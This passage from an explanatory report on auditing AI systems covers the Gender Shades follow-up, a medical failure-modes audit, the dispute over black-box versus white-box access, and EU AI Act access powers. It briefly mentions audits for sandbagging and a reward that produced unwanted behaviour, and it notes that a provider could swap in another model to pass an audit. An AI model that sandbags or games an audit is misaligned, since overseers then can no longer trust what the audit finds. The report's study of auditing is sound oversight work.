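| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The error rate fell most for darker-skinned women, the group for which the auditors had found the worst failures. It fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for them, but by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, since there had been little to correct. The follow-up therefore worked as a test of the repair, and it could also reveal harm to other groups. For example, Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned men rose slightly, from 0.7% to 1.3%. The companies couldn't have trained on the test photographs, because the researchers hadn't shared them.

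Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Their overall error rates, 8.7% and 6.6%, were well above those of the three previously audited companies.

This comparison suggests that the audit prompted the repairs, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they may have improved too. The audited companies might also have released better versions without the audit, although the size of the improvements in the groups it singled out makes that less likely. It is also unclear how much the usefulness of the finding contributed and how much the pressure of bad publicity did, because the companies got both.

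Gender Shades described to developers the people for whom their product failed. It did not locate the cause in the software or its training data, but developers could investigate further with their own access. A New York audit also reports results by group, but a rejected job applicant may or may not be a failing case. In Gender Shades, every error is a failing case because each photograph has a known label. The Gender Shades results also went directly to the companies that could change the software, while a New York audit goes to an employer that usually can't.

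### A medical audit that starts from failures

Hospitals, like those employers, seldom build the AI they use. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) propose an audit with tasks for both the hospital and the developer. They aim to find out how a system fails and what to do about it, rather than to rule it acceptable or unacceptable.

They count any inaccurate output as an error. They also count a correct output reached by a clearly flawed route, such as diagnosing skin cancer from a surgeon's ink marks on the skin, because the system will probably be wrong when the marks are missing. A "failure mode" is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions, so describing one means stating those conditions as well as the failure.

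The auditors first define what the system is for and map the parts that could contribute to an error, including the system's users. They then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which they list the ways the system could fail and the harm each failure could do, rank the risks, and plan a response to each. For testing, Liu and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in known errors, comparing groups of patients, and trying to make the system fail.

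For the medication assistant, such a list might have included "weight arrives in pounds" before any patient got an overdose. A few test notes in pounds would then have exposed the fault, without a random sample of 500 patients. The hospital could have changed its form while the developer looked for the cause. But somebody would have had to think of pounds, and Liu and colleagues warn that these analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They cite an audit of software that detects hip fractures, which shows that auditors can carry out the method, but this one example doesn't show that it prevents more harm than an ordinary test.

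### The dispute over access

The Gender Shades auditors didn't need inside access because the companies themselves searched for the defects. Researchers disagree about how much more access auditors need when a company won't do this or can't be trusted to.

Cen and Alur want black-box access as the minimum, with more access only when an audit needs it. Wider access can expose trade secrets and personal data, weaken security, and require more money and expertise than auditors have. Black-box tests avoid most of these problems. Cen and Alur acknowledge that such tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not give an injured person enough evidence for a legal claim.

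Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately. With white-box access, auditors can find failing inputs more efficiently by using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. They can also train the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. With outside-the-box access, they can trace a problem to a dataset or a decision by the developer.

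Much of the disagreement comes from different goals for an audit. Cen and Alur have in mind a standard test that regulators can run on many systems, so it can't be tailored to the internals of each one. Casper and colleagues want close scrutiny of a single system, which is more like what an auditor needs to locate a fault.

Since then, white-box access has given mixed results in AuditBench and the UK sandbagging game. Training records have been more useful: OpenAI used them to find the reward behind the goblins, and AuditBench's researchers used them to find the bug in their own data. An auditor who wants to know where a fault came from, and can get only one kind of extra access, should probably ask for the training records rather than the weights.

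Developers have reasons to resist both requests. A competitor or criminal who copied the weights would have the model, and training data may contain personal information or trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than direct access to source code for checking a system's performance. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

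They describe three ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- **Technical.** The developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets the auditor run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.
- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure research environment.
- **Legal.** Binding duties protect what the auditor sees, as they do in audits in other industries.

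Under the first arrangement, an auditor could train a probe on the medication assistant and leave with only the probe's accuracy. But the auditor would still need assurance that the model behind the interface was the one nurses were using, since a provider could substitute another model to pass the audit.

### Legal powers and the contents of reports

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can do so when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

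When a high-risk system needs an outside assessment, the Act's Annex 7 gives the assessors access to training and test data where relevant. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This order suits tracing a fault to its origin, but the duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Access helps the developer only if the auditor passes on what they found. New York's published summary must give the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The law doesn't require a failing case, a suspected cause or a recommended fix.

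Gerchick and colleagues would also have each report give the tool's version number and the period the data cover. They want employers to keep old reports online and send every report to a public collection, so that anyone can follow a tool from one year to the next. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, because finding no problem is much weaker evidence when an auditor could only query the system than when the auditor also searched the training data.

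Brundage and colleagues want every report to recommend fixes, and the scheme for comprehension audits includes a named manager. These would give the developer more to work with than a New York audit does. But a recommended fix may not work if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, so the report should also include the failing inputs and the edits that stopped the failure. The developer can then rerun them and check whether the auditor was right.
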